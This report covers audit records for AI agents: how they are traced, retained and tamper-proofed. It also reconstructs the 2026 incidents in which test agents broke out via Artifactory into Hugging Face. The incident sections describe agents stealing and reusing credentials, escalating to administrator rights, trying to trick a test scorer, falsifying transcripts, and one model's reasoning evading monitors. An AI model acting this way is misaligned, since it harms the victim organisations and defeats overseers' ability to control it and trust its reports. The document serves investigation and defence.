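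The 28% represents about 80 people's opinions of their own organisations. The Alliance did not test whether those organisations could trace a particular action. Other answers in the survey make a low figure plausible, since only 21% maintained a real-time inventory of their agents and 44% used or planned to use static API keys. Cloud Security Alliance's later survey, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), found that 68% could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's.

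The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that companies be able to trace each meaningful action to the agent, the person or system that initiated it, the authorization in force at the time, and the environment and policies under which it ran. Those details would have led the investigator to the policy decision on order 7802, but she would still have needed the inputs to find message 291.

### Three formats compared

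Besanson proposes an attribution record with six parts: the chain of people and agents behind an action, the agent that planned it, the agent that carried it out, the tool used, the authority they all had in common, and the rules checked and their results. Each entry in the full trace also includes the state before and after the action. When one agent hands work to another, the trace branches and keeps the second agent's records in full. A summary such as "the agent decided to pay" would omit which agent made the decision and on whose authority.

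Because the format is strict, ordinary software can check the records without access to the model or its prompts. Besanson's checker verifies that the system evaluated every applicable rule, did so at a suitable point, responded as the rule required, and recorded a valid chain of authority. The number of checks grows with the number of actions multiplied by the number of rules, so 1,200 calls and six rules would need at most about 7,200 checks. The checker found no discrepancies in 50 simulated runs. However, Besanson's own software produced the traces, so the result is weak evidence of how complete a commercial product's records would be.

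OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs record their own activity. It calls the record of one operation, such as a call to a model, a span. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for an agent's identifier and version, its conversation, the model requested and the model that generated the response. The conventions define no field for a sponsor, a mandate or a policy decision, so a company would have to add its own.

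They also mention sampling, which means keeping only some traces. That is sensible for measuring speed, but a company that kept 10% of traces at random would have a 90% chance of losing the one it needed for order 7802. It should therefore keep the traces of every call that changes something. The format may also change. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June and had made no official release there by 21 August.

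CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, records the session name, which can hold the run identifier. AWS also offers a second label, the source identity. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, this label applies to every AWS action in the session, stays in place if the program takes on another role, and cannot change during the session. An administrator can require either label before a program can use a role. The invoice company could put the run in the session name and the mandate number in the source identity.

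For access that a customer delegates to an outside vendor's product, AWS's *CloudTrail* describes a field containing the vendor's account number. The field distinguishes the vendor's actions from the customer's but does not identify which of the vendor's agents acted.

Here is how the three formats answer the investigator's questions:

| Question | Besanson | OpenTelemetry | AWS CloudTrail |
|---|---|---|---|
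| **What changed?** | Action, with the state before and after | Tool call, but not necessarily its effect | The request to AWS |
| **Which run?** | One trace per run | Conversation identifier | Session name |
| **Whose authority?** | Full chain and shared authority | No field | Role and source identity |
| **Which instructions and model?** | Not required | Versions and model; text of instructions is optional | No |
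| **What had it read?** | State and observations | Full messages, if the company records them | Only reads within AWS |
| **What did policy decide?** | Every rule and its result | No field | Whether AWS refused the request |

The company can combine them. The runtime would use OpenTelemetry's names, the gateway would add the authority and policy fields from Besanson's format, and CloudTrail would record access to the old orders stored at AWS. An administrator would have to turn on logging for reads of individual stored files, which CloudTrail does not log by default. All three logs would need the same run identifier.

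### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not matching suppliers' invoices. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article specifies which fields to log only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places.

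Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system or sell it under their own name, to keep its automatic logs. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

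The National Law Review reported that the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

A company could keep six months of logs and still be unable to trace a decision, because the Act does not require a run identifier or a mandate number. US credit law is stricter about content. When a lender refuses credit, Regulation B requires it to give reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. The US consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on AI credit decisions in May 2025, but the requirement still applies because it is in the regulation itself. Guda and colleagues found that none of the agent frameworks in their deployment produced a suitable record for each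 decision without extra software.

### Full text, privacy and leaked secrets

The investigator solved the case of order 7802 by reading two emails. The simplest way to ensure that such text is available is to log everything the model receives and writes. OpenTelemetry leaves this logging off by default and warns that the messages are likely to contain personal data.

The invoice mailbox contains the names and bank details of self-employed suppliers, perhaps a complaint about an employee, and the two-year-old email with a database password. If the agent reads that email, a full-text log will hold another copy of the password, visible to everyone who can search the log. If the log were stolen, staff would have to treat any credentials in it as stolen too.

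A single agent's audit records need little storage. At 1,200 calls a day and 1.5 kilobytes per record, they take up about 660 megabytes a year. Saving the full text of the same number of model requests, at 40 kilobytes each, would take about 17.5 gigabytes a year. A thousand similar workflows would need 17.5 terabytes, and some logging services charge for every gigabyte they receive. Much of this text is repeated because the runtime sends the same instructions and earlier messages with each request. The company can store each text once and refer to it by its hash.

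The audit record may not need its own copy of the emails. It can contain the identifier and hash of message 291, while the text stays in the mailbox under the mailbox's access rules. The investigator opens the email and checks that its hash still matches. This fails if somebody has deleted the email, so the company has to prevent deletion for as long as it may need the evidence. Hashes do not hide short, predictable values. Someone could compute the hash of every plausible bank account number and look for a match, so for such values the company should use a hash that depends on a secret key.

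Some text exists only in the runtime, such as the model's replies and the exact selection of messages it received. The company could keep this text for calls that change something or that the gateway refuses, and delete the rest after a few days. Before saving any of it, the company should run software that removes passwords and keys. This software recognises keys in a standard format well but can miss a password in the middle of a sentence, so the company should also encrypt the saved text, allow only named investigators to open it, and log each time they do.

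The structured records and the full text can have different retention periods. The structured records contain little personal information, so the company could keep them for as long as it keeps its accounting records. For the full text, 30 days is probably too short, since METR took three weeks just to notice the theft and a supplier may dispute a payment months later. Six months would cover most payment disputes, provided the company pauses deletion for any run under investigation.

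## Whether the audit record can be trusted

The investigator of order 7802 trusted the record of proposal 88214 without checking it. Somebody could have edited it after 02:31. The software could also have left out an event, such as a third email that the model read, or written something false. A trustworthy record is unaltered, complete and true when written, and a safeguard for one of these properties may not protect the others.

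In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the software of a coding agent called aider so that it kept false records of its own runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The software protected each record with a hash chain, a standard way to reveal later edits. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs because nobody had altered the records after the software wrote them.

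### Who writes the log and who can change it

The basic protection is to have components outside the agent's control write the logs. For the invoice agent, these are the gateway, the authorization server and the services. They send their entries to a separate store, where the agent's account cannot edit or delete anything. The runtime must also send entries, so the company gives it a credential that can only add them.

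The people who run the agent should not administer the store that holds its audit record. Otherwise, an intruder with the technical owner's password could misuse the agent and then erase the evidence. Some storage services can also block all changes to a file until a set date.

This arrangement protects the company from its agent and from most intruders, but an outsider still has to trust the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log does not remove the need to trust the operator if the operator also runs the log.

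Companies that want something other than the runtime to write the audit record may have to build that themselves. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks (software kits for building agents) and found that in every one, only the runtime wrote the record. Three kept an append-only log, but the runtime wrote that too.

### How a hash chain reveals an edit

A hash chain makes the hash of each record depend on all the records before it:

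`h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ r_i)`

Here r_i is record number i, h_(i−1) is the previous hash, ‖ means joining the two, and H is the hash function. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. The table shows three records from the invoice run, with invented four-character hashes in place of the usual 64-character ones.

| Record | Original hash | Hash after an edit to record 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **1.** Read order 7802 | 9b4e | 9b4e |
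| **2.** Create proposal 88214 for €4,800 | 27d1 | 5e93 |
| **3.** Finish invoice 5530 | c80a | 1f6b |

If an intruder changes the amount in record 2 to €2,400, the new text produces the hash 5e93, which does not match the stored 27d1, so a check fails. But the formula is public, so an intruder who can write to the whole log can replace the second and third hashes with 5e93 and 1f6b, and the chain will pass the check.

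If another organisation, or a store that the intruder cannot reach, already holds c80a, the final hash no longer matches and the edit can be detected. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' calls, relies on such an outside copy to detect a complete rewrite. Its chain covers hashes of the sensitive text, not the text itself, so a company can erase old emails from its records and still verify the chain.

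The last entry in a log needs extra protection because no later entry can reveal a change to it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone detected the changes at every position except the last entry. Adding a hash over each batch of 100 records allowed changes there to be detected too in this test.

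An intruder can still rewrite or delete any records made after the last outside copy. The invoice agent makes about 600 calls an hour, so a copy every 100 calls leaves up to ten minutes of records exposed. Without any outside copy, an intruder could delete the last 50 records of a run and leave a shorter chain that passes every check.

Recording events this way adds little overhead. In tests on mostly artificial workloads, Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system took a median of 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for plain logging, and stored 512 bytes per event instead of 272. At that speed, recording the invoice agent's 1,200 calls would take about 0.06 seconds a night. In *AuditWeave* (2026), hash-chained recording took 93 times as long as adding an entry to a simple list, but it still handled about 44,600 events per second on one processor core.

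Bindschaedler and colleagues also published hashes on a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network. That would come to about $10 a year for the invoice agent. They consider blockchain publication worthwhile when organisations in a dispute have not agreed in advance on a neutral party to hold the hashes. For a company's internal audits, they think a hash chain and write-once storage are enough.

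### Events that never reached the log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an invented example of a firm that says a person approves every external email with an attachment. Its agent's log is signed and hash-chained, passes every check, and contains three such emails. The mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have sent it from the account, which is shared.

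Zhao and colleagues prove that no check of the agent's log alone can settle the firm's claim that the agent sends no email without approval. If the agent sends three approved emails in one month, and in another month also sends a fourth without approval and leaves it out of the log, the two logs are identical. Any check must then give the same answer for both months, although the claim is true only for the first. Signatures don't help, because both logs carry valid ones. One email confirmed to have been sent without approval would disprove the claim, but proving it requires a record that would have shown any such email.

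Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend naming a second writer for every type of consequential action and comparing the two records in both directions. The invoice company could compare the gateway's log with the payment queue's every morning. If the queue has 401 proposals from the agent and the gateway has 400, one proposal may have bypassed the gateway. If the gateway has one more than the queue, the connection may have failed before the queue accepted the proposal, or somebody may have deleted it from the queue.

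Dai and colleagues built a second log that recorded the programs a coding agent started, the files it changed and all traffic between the agent and its model. In one set of tests, comparing this log with the agent's own record exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the results may not hold for agents that run for days.

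The comparison also uncovered a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, sometimes rejected a reply from the model and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs, and the records still looked complete.

Reading an audit record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second log. When Dai and colleagues showed people individual records, the participants, by majority verdict, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones. The model that best distinguished the two flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones.

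Two logs can match because both contain the same false information. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the agent's record, and the log of model traffic also contained the false result. A separate log of how each program ended exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had actually failed. Similarly, the invoice company's logs can show that a supplier promised a delivery by email, but only the warehouse can confirm that the goods arrived.

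### Receipts signed by the service

The payment queue could also issue a signed receipt for every call. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes a system in which the service that receives a call signs a statement of what it observed. The statement contains the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and result. The service encrypts the statement so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log that independent witnesses help protect from later changes.

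The queue's signed receipt makes it possible to detect when an agent's runtime has invented or altered its record of a call. If the runtime recorded a proposal for €2,400 but the queue received one for €4,800, the hash in the receipt would match only the €4,800 proposal. The runtime could not forge a receipt to match its own record because it lacks the queue's private key.

How far a signed audit record can be trusted depends on what signs it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a runtime that signs receipts for tool calls with a key the model cannot reach. These receipts can reveal when a model's output reports a call that never happened, but they don't protect against a runtime that signs false receipts.

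Figuera acknowledges that an action that involves no participating service leaves no receipt. A service could also collude with the agent's operator, and the public log could withhold receipts, returning ten when it holds twenty. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, but services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera put adoption at zero in May 2026. For now, a company would have to negotiate with each vendor to get them.

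### The agent's own transcript

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found falsified passages, all on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. That figure comes from one unusual incident, so it is weak evidence of how often agents falsify records in ordinary work. But an investigator cannot assume that a whole transcript is accurate because most of it is.

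She should use the transcript to decide where to look, then confirm each important action in a log that the agent cannot write to. If the transcript for order 7802 records that the model read message 291, she can check the gateway's log to confirm that the mailbox returned the message. If the model provider keeps a copy of the request, she can use it to confirm that the text reached the model. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their second log exactly. The invoice company should find out in advance whether its provider stores requests and for how long.

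### Reasoning text as evidence of why an agent acted

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. For order 7802, this text might include the supplier's request for payment of the whole order, which would lead the investigator to message 291. The services' logs contain nothing comparable. METR's investigators used such text to study why agents had joined an attack they recognised was outside their tasks.

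Researchers disagree about how far to trust a model's reasoning in the audit record, because the model may not mention what influenced it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions that contained hints. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. An earlier study that Young cites found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

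These rates may not apply to agents that process invoices. But an email can influence an agent much as a hint influences an answer, so reasoning that never mentions message 291 is weak evidence that the message had no effect. The company should also save the reasoning, not only the final explanation. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers.

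*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) argues that the difficulty of a task affects whether a model's written reasoning influences its answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) warns that a strong model can often solve a problem first and write a plausible explanation afterwards. Matching an invoice to an order is easy for a current model, so its stated reasons may reveal little about how it decided.

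Young cites researchers who argue that the reasoning text can still be highly informative for monitoring when it leaves things out. Bindschaedler and colleagues nevertheless exclude it from their audit record, noting that it varies between models, that it may reveal private information, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. If the contract allows it, the invoice company could keep the reasoning with its other restricted text and use it to find leads to investigate.

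A model's written reasoning may be becoming a less useful source for audits. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information when it misbehaves. OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

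OpenAI cautions that its findings on evasion come largely from tests of that kind, and reports that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate security restrictions. It still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) they feared other companies would extend the design used in Astra until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all.

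### Why a rerun may turn out differently

If the investigator instead runs the agent again, it may not repeat the mistake. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same input can lead to different actions. The order database will also have changed since Thursday, and one different reply early in the run can alter every call after it.

She should therefore start from the last request the model received before it proposed the payment, and use a test system that returns the recorded results. For this she needs:

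- the full text of that request, including the standing instructions and earlier messages in their original order;
- the list of tools and their descriptions;
- the dated version of the model, and settings such as the degree of randomness;
- the tool results, including errors, and any date or time given to the model;
- the versions of the runtime and the tools.

Even with a full audit record, an auditor needs repeated trials to find out why a model acted as it did. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked a model to explain a short program, and it misdescribed one function in 26 of 30 responses. When they gave the function's two inputs neutral names, the model made the error in only 1 of 30. They also found that the cause of a model's behaviour was often hard to predict from its written reasoning, for models that produce it.

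The investigator can refine her test of message 291 in the same way, by running 30 trials on the original email and 30 on a copy without the sentence asking the company to pay for the whole order. If she removed the entire email, she would also remove the news about the delivery and could not tell which part had mattered.

If the agent makes the mistake in 10% of trials, it has a 35% chance of getting ten trials in a row right and a 4% chance of getting thirty right. Failing to reproduce the overpayment would therefore not show that the record was false. If the agent made the mistake often with the sentence and rarely without it, she would have good evidence that the sentence makes this model overpay, but she still could not be certain that it caused the proposal at 02:31.

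## What investigators could reconstruct from the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. This was harder to investigate than the example of order 7802, which involved a single payment with a full record. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers each published a reconstruction. They worked from different records, so readers can check one account against another.

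The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can find software flaws and turn them into working attacks. To measure their full ability, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It kept them in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store OpenAI hosted in its research environment. METR reports that these experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, so nobody could have watched each run.

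### The warning of 27 June

Many of the sandboxes used the same Artifactory credential, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Since May, agents had been using it to leave notes for one another in the package store. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used the shared credential and a flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator rights, and one of them created a permanent account.

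The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders linked the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. The logs were therefore good enough to identify the source of the activity within the company, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop, and OpenAI let the activity continue. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

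Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable. On 5 July, responders found the unauthorised account, took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, lists the revocation under 4 July. OpenAI's later report separates the outage from the revocation, so 5 July is the better date for the revocation.

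OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory without the shared credential and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the public internet again. Agents also set up a new message board that day through a part of Artifactory that, according to Willison, required no login. Removing the shared credential had closed one route to administrator rights, but requests made without a login don't give investigators even a shared account name to search for.

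### One credential for several clusters

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's dataset-processing software to read internal files and then to run their own commands. An investigator relying only on account names at that stage would have suspected the credentials' owners rather than the agents.

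Hugging Face runs its services on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines called a cluster. The agents' first commands ran inside one program. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* describes how they got much further by reading stored secrets. One secret object held 136 keys, including one to the company's private network and the credential for an internal connector. Several clusters shared the connector credential, which belonged to the Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights. An agent used it to gain administrator control of two clusters within one second.

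OpenAI describes the extent more narrowly, saying that the agent had administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and created a privileged program in another. It also says the agent used the credential to list about 54 destinations. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a credential can permit more than its holder uses. An investigator should record the credential's permissions as well as the agent's known actions, because the permissions show where to look for further damage.

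Separate credentials for each cluster would have forced the agents to steal a new one each time they moved to another cluster, but would not have protected the cluster where the attack began. A storage service's account there could create programs anywhere in the cluster, and the agents used it to take over a machine and spread to eleven. Hugging Face therefore had two excessive permissions to fix, one that let an intruder take over a cluster and another that let the intruder into the next one.

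Other stolen keys made the logs harder to interpret. Agents used the network key to enroll an outside machine in Hugging Face's private network, which got them past the network restrictions on the company's source code. IP address restrictions kept a stolen Drift token out of Okta's Salesforce account in 2025, but they give little protection once a thief can join the approved network. Agents also took signing keys and forged a token that let them download a 731-megabyte private file. A forged token can name any principal, so the name in the log may be false even though the signature is valid.

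By the time the intrusion ended, agents had run code on 41 of the programs that process Hugging Face's datasets and copied four private code repositories. The credentials they obtained included:

- database credentials
- three types of token for the company's messaging platform
- a private key for its source code
- a cloud service account key
- dozens of API keys for outside services

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials and tokens, then began replacing other secrets as a precaution. The company also advised users to replace their access tokens. The disclosure does not list the replaced credentials individually.

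On 13 July, agents stole the key that OpenAI's Artifactory used to sign its tokens. Six days later, agents running a different model found a copy that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators. OpenAI had not replaced the key because it did not yet know about the theft. The later agents did not need to communicate with the earlier ones, so an investigator who looked only for messages between them would have missed the connection.

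### How OpenAI identified its own agents

Hugging Face first detected the intrusion through a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The system linked several weak signals, but according to TryHackMe, a security training site, it did not raise the alert's severity or notify the on-call team, which delayed the response. The main intrusion began on a Saturday. According to SANS, each of the early probes had fallen below the threshold for escalation. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

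On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but it did not know which model the agents used or who was running them. It suggested that they used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data.

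OpenAI received another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about unusual identity-related calls from accounts associated with Artifactory. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took control of the underlying machine and read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials may be able to interfere with monitoring, which is another reason to keep logs in a separate store.

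Responders made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July. They found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had been using, and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It also told OpenAI that it had found the same storage account, and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, in its investigation.

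Each of these matches would have been weaker evidence alone. An unrelated thief could have used OpenAI's server to hide where an attack came from, and several thieves could have copied the same leaked credential. Together, the credentials, the storage account and the server name made a coincidence very unlikely, and OpenAI could then use records of its own runs to determine which models were involved. OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July. Identification had taken four days from Hugging Face's announcement and 23 days from the first alert at OpenAI.

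### What Hugging Face's logs could establish

Hugging Face, the victim, published a detailed reconstruction of the attack, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The company counted about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

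Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, gives a total of 17,613. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to the same number (3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130). All these figures come from Hugging Face's data, so their agreement rules out an addition error but does not independently confirm the count.

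The whole period lasts 107 hours and 46 minutes, including the agents' earlier work on an outside machine from which they launched the attack. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the agent spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face. This roughly matches OpenAI's records, which date the first confirmed leak of internal information to 04:38 UTC on 11 July, 57 hours and 36 minutes (2.4 days) before the last recorded action.

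The two accounts match less well at the start of the period. The first action Hugging Face recorded came about six hours before the time OpenAI gives for an agent first running code on that outside machine. The earlier actions may have been failed attempts. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, so the total measures how active the agents were, not how much harm they did.

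Hugging Face could reconstruct so much because it recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside machine and matched them to the records of its dataset processors and its API. Many of the agents' commands were encrypted, and Hugging Face used a language model to decipher most of them. Commercial models had refused because the material looked like an attack, so the company ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. An investigator should choose and test such a model before an incident.

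The material was also misleading in places. SANS describes events cluttered with the agents' monologues and with test code that resembled malicious software. A person or a model had to decide which entries were real actions against Hugging Face, and different rules would have produced a different count.

A smaller set of evidence is valuable for checking Hugging Face's and OpenAI's accounts of part of the attack, because neither company could have changed it. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes how a security firm's monitoring automatically catalogued two public repositories where the agents left files for later collection. The firm listed 544 files and retrieved 510 of them. The uploads began shortly after 17:00 UTC on 11 July and continued for just over eight and a half hours. That covers only 8% of the attack, but it coincides with the period when the agents were gaining more powerful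 access.

Hugging Face used its records to identify which machines and credentials the agents used and which data they reached. It found that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym or a related test. It could not identify who operated the agents, and its summary describes a single agent, although METR later counted about 700. If many agents use the same stolen credential from the same outside machine, the target has little way to tell them apart.

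### What the agents' messages and transcripts added

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI. They had over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' reasoning. From these, they estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of those had joined the attack.

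The agents gave themselves names on the board, so the researchers could often see which agent had asked another to do something. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that could be traced to it. The sample is small, so the true share could be from about 17% to 48%.

No delegation token recorded these handovers. One agent read another's message and acted on it with whatever credentials it could find. The chain of names in a token records who formally delegated authority, but not which agent persuaded another to act. An investigator would need the messages to identify that agent, just as the invoice company's investigator needed message 291.

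The messages also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face believed that the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. METR's explanation has better support because its researchers could read what the agents wrote before and during the attack. Hugging Face had to infer the agents' goal from the files they took, which could have served either one.

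METR's evidence has limits too. The researchers reconstructed some timestamps, and their data were missing a small fraction of the relevant activity. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some transcripts contained falsified passages, as the previous section described. Many agents stopped early on 12 July, and the researchers could not find out why.

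METR's data came from OpenAI, which could also redact non-public information from the published report. According to METR, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report says otherwise. OpenAI also supplied a broader set of transcripts after METR complained of gaps. Agreement between METR and OpenAI is still weaker confirmation than the match with Hugging Face, which collected its evidence before it knew whose agents were responsible.

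Even with all these records, it would be hard to assign every command in Hugging Face's logs to one agent. On 11 July, Hugging Face recorded an action every 11 seconds on average, so if a timestamp in a transcript could be wrong by a minute in either direction, about 11 actions would match it. Their content would sometimes identify the right one, but agents copied one another's methods, so several might be nearly identical. A run identifier that Hugging Face could read would have solved this, but agents using stolen credentials had no reason to supply one.

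### Other incidents that came to light later

In its investigation, OpenAI also found an earlier case of agents using other people's accounts. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run found six exposed Hugging Face tokens, created a repository with them, and set up a small program on Hugging Face to relay their web requests. An internal team had noticed some forbidden internet access around that time. OpenAI could reconstruct the events to the minute because its own web cache had logged the requests. OpenAI found no evidence of a connection to the July attack.

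The Hacker News reports that agents also entered four accounts on four other services during the July attack. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. Each service's log would show an ordinary user signing in with a valid credential. The services depended on OpenAI to tell them what had happened, much as Drift's customers had depended on Salesloft in 2025.

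The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases, according to Delinea's *Every credential was a read*. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained access to three organisations' production systems during misconfigured security tests. The models used techniques as basic as guessing weak passwords. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches dated back to April and that a malicious software package published by one model ran on 15 systems.

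Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case. The security company Security Arsenal (2026) reported on 10 September that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The disclosure came more than seven months after the break-in. A company that deletes its agents' full text after six months, long enough for most payment disputes, could have lost the evidence by then. Companies that let agents run code or reach the internet should therefore keep that text for at least a year.

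| Event | Detection | Attribution | Notification | Record that made attribution possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents use exposed Hugging Face tokens, 26 May** | An OpenAI team notices some forbidden internet access at about the time | OpenAI's later investigation | OpenAI's technical report | Logs of OpenAI's web cache |
| **Agents take over Artifactory, 26 June to 5 July** | Alerts on 27 June and 5 July | Responders link the first alert to ExploitGym | OpenAI tells Artifactory's developer about the flaw on 6 July | Network monitoring and the server's stored files |
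| **Agents break into Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July** | Hugging Face's automated sorting of alerts | OpenAI identifies its agents on 20 July | Hugging Face announces the attack on 16 July; OpenAI tells Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July | Matching credentials, storage account and server name |
| **Claude models enter three organisations' systems, from April** | Anthropic's search after the Hugging Face attack | Anthropic identifies three of its models | Public disclosure on 30 July | Probably Anthropic's records of its tests |
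| **An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems, January** | Not before Anthropic's own review, as far as its disclosures indicate | Anthropic identifies the model | Public disclosure in September | Probably Anthropic's records of its tests |

In every row, the company that ran the agents held the records needed to identify them. The targets could detect an intrusion and measure its effects, but only the operator could connect those effects to a particular run and model. An organisation under attack should therefore publish or share technical details early, even if it doesn't know who is responsible, because the operator may not know either.

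### A procedure for reconstructing what agents did

An investigator can combine the methods that worked in these cases into one procedure:

1. Copy the records before anyone deletes or overwrites them, following the emergency sequence described earlier. Include evidence outside the company, such as the agent's files on other services and any copies that security firms have made.
2. Put every event on one clock. Find several events that appear in two logs and measure the difference between their times. If the invoice company's gateway is consistently two seconds behind the payment queue, the investigator can correct for it, but she should keep the original times and state the remaining margin of error.
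3. List every credential that the agent used or could read. For each one, record where it was stored, what it could open, when somebody first misused it and when the company replaced it. Then compare the tokens that services accepted with those that the authorization server issued. If a service accepted a token that the server never issued, somebody may have forged it.
4. Look for the same details in records that different organisations kept. Useful ones include server names, outside accounts, file hashes and credentials. Two companies can compare hashes of long random keys without revealing the keys to each other. This is unsafe for passwords, which people can guess.
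5. Separate attempts from effects, using the target service's own log to establish which attempts succeeded.
6. Attribute each action only as far as the evidence allows. The investigator may be able to name the account but not the run, or the run but not the agent that suggested the action. She should record these as separate findings with their own levels of confidence.
7. Check a random sample of any work that a language model has done. Suppose a model sorts 17,613 events and a person finds 10 mistakes in a sample of 200. The error rate is then about 5%, and probably between 3% and 9%, so there may be anywhere from about 500 to 1,600 mistakes in the full set.
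8. Consider motive after establishing what happened, and use the agent's reasoning as a source of leads. Then search older runs for the same credentials and methods, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

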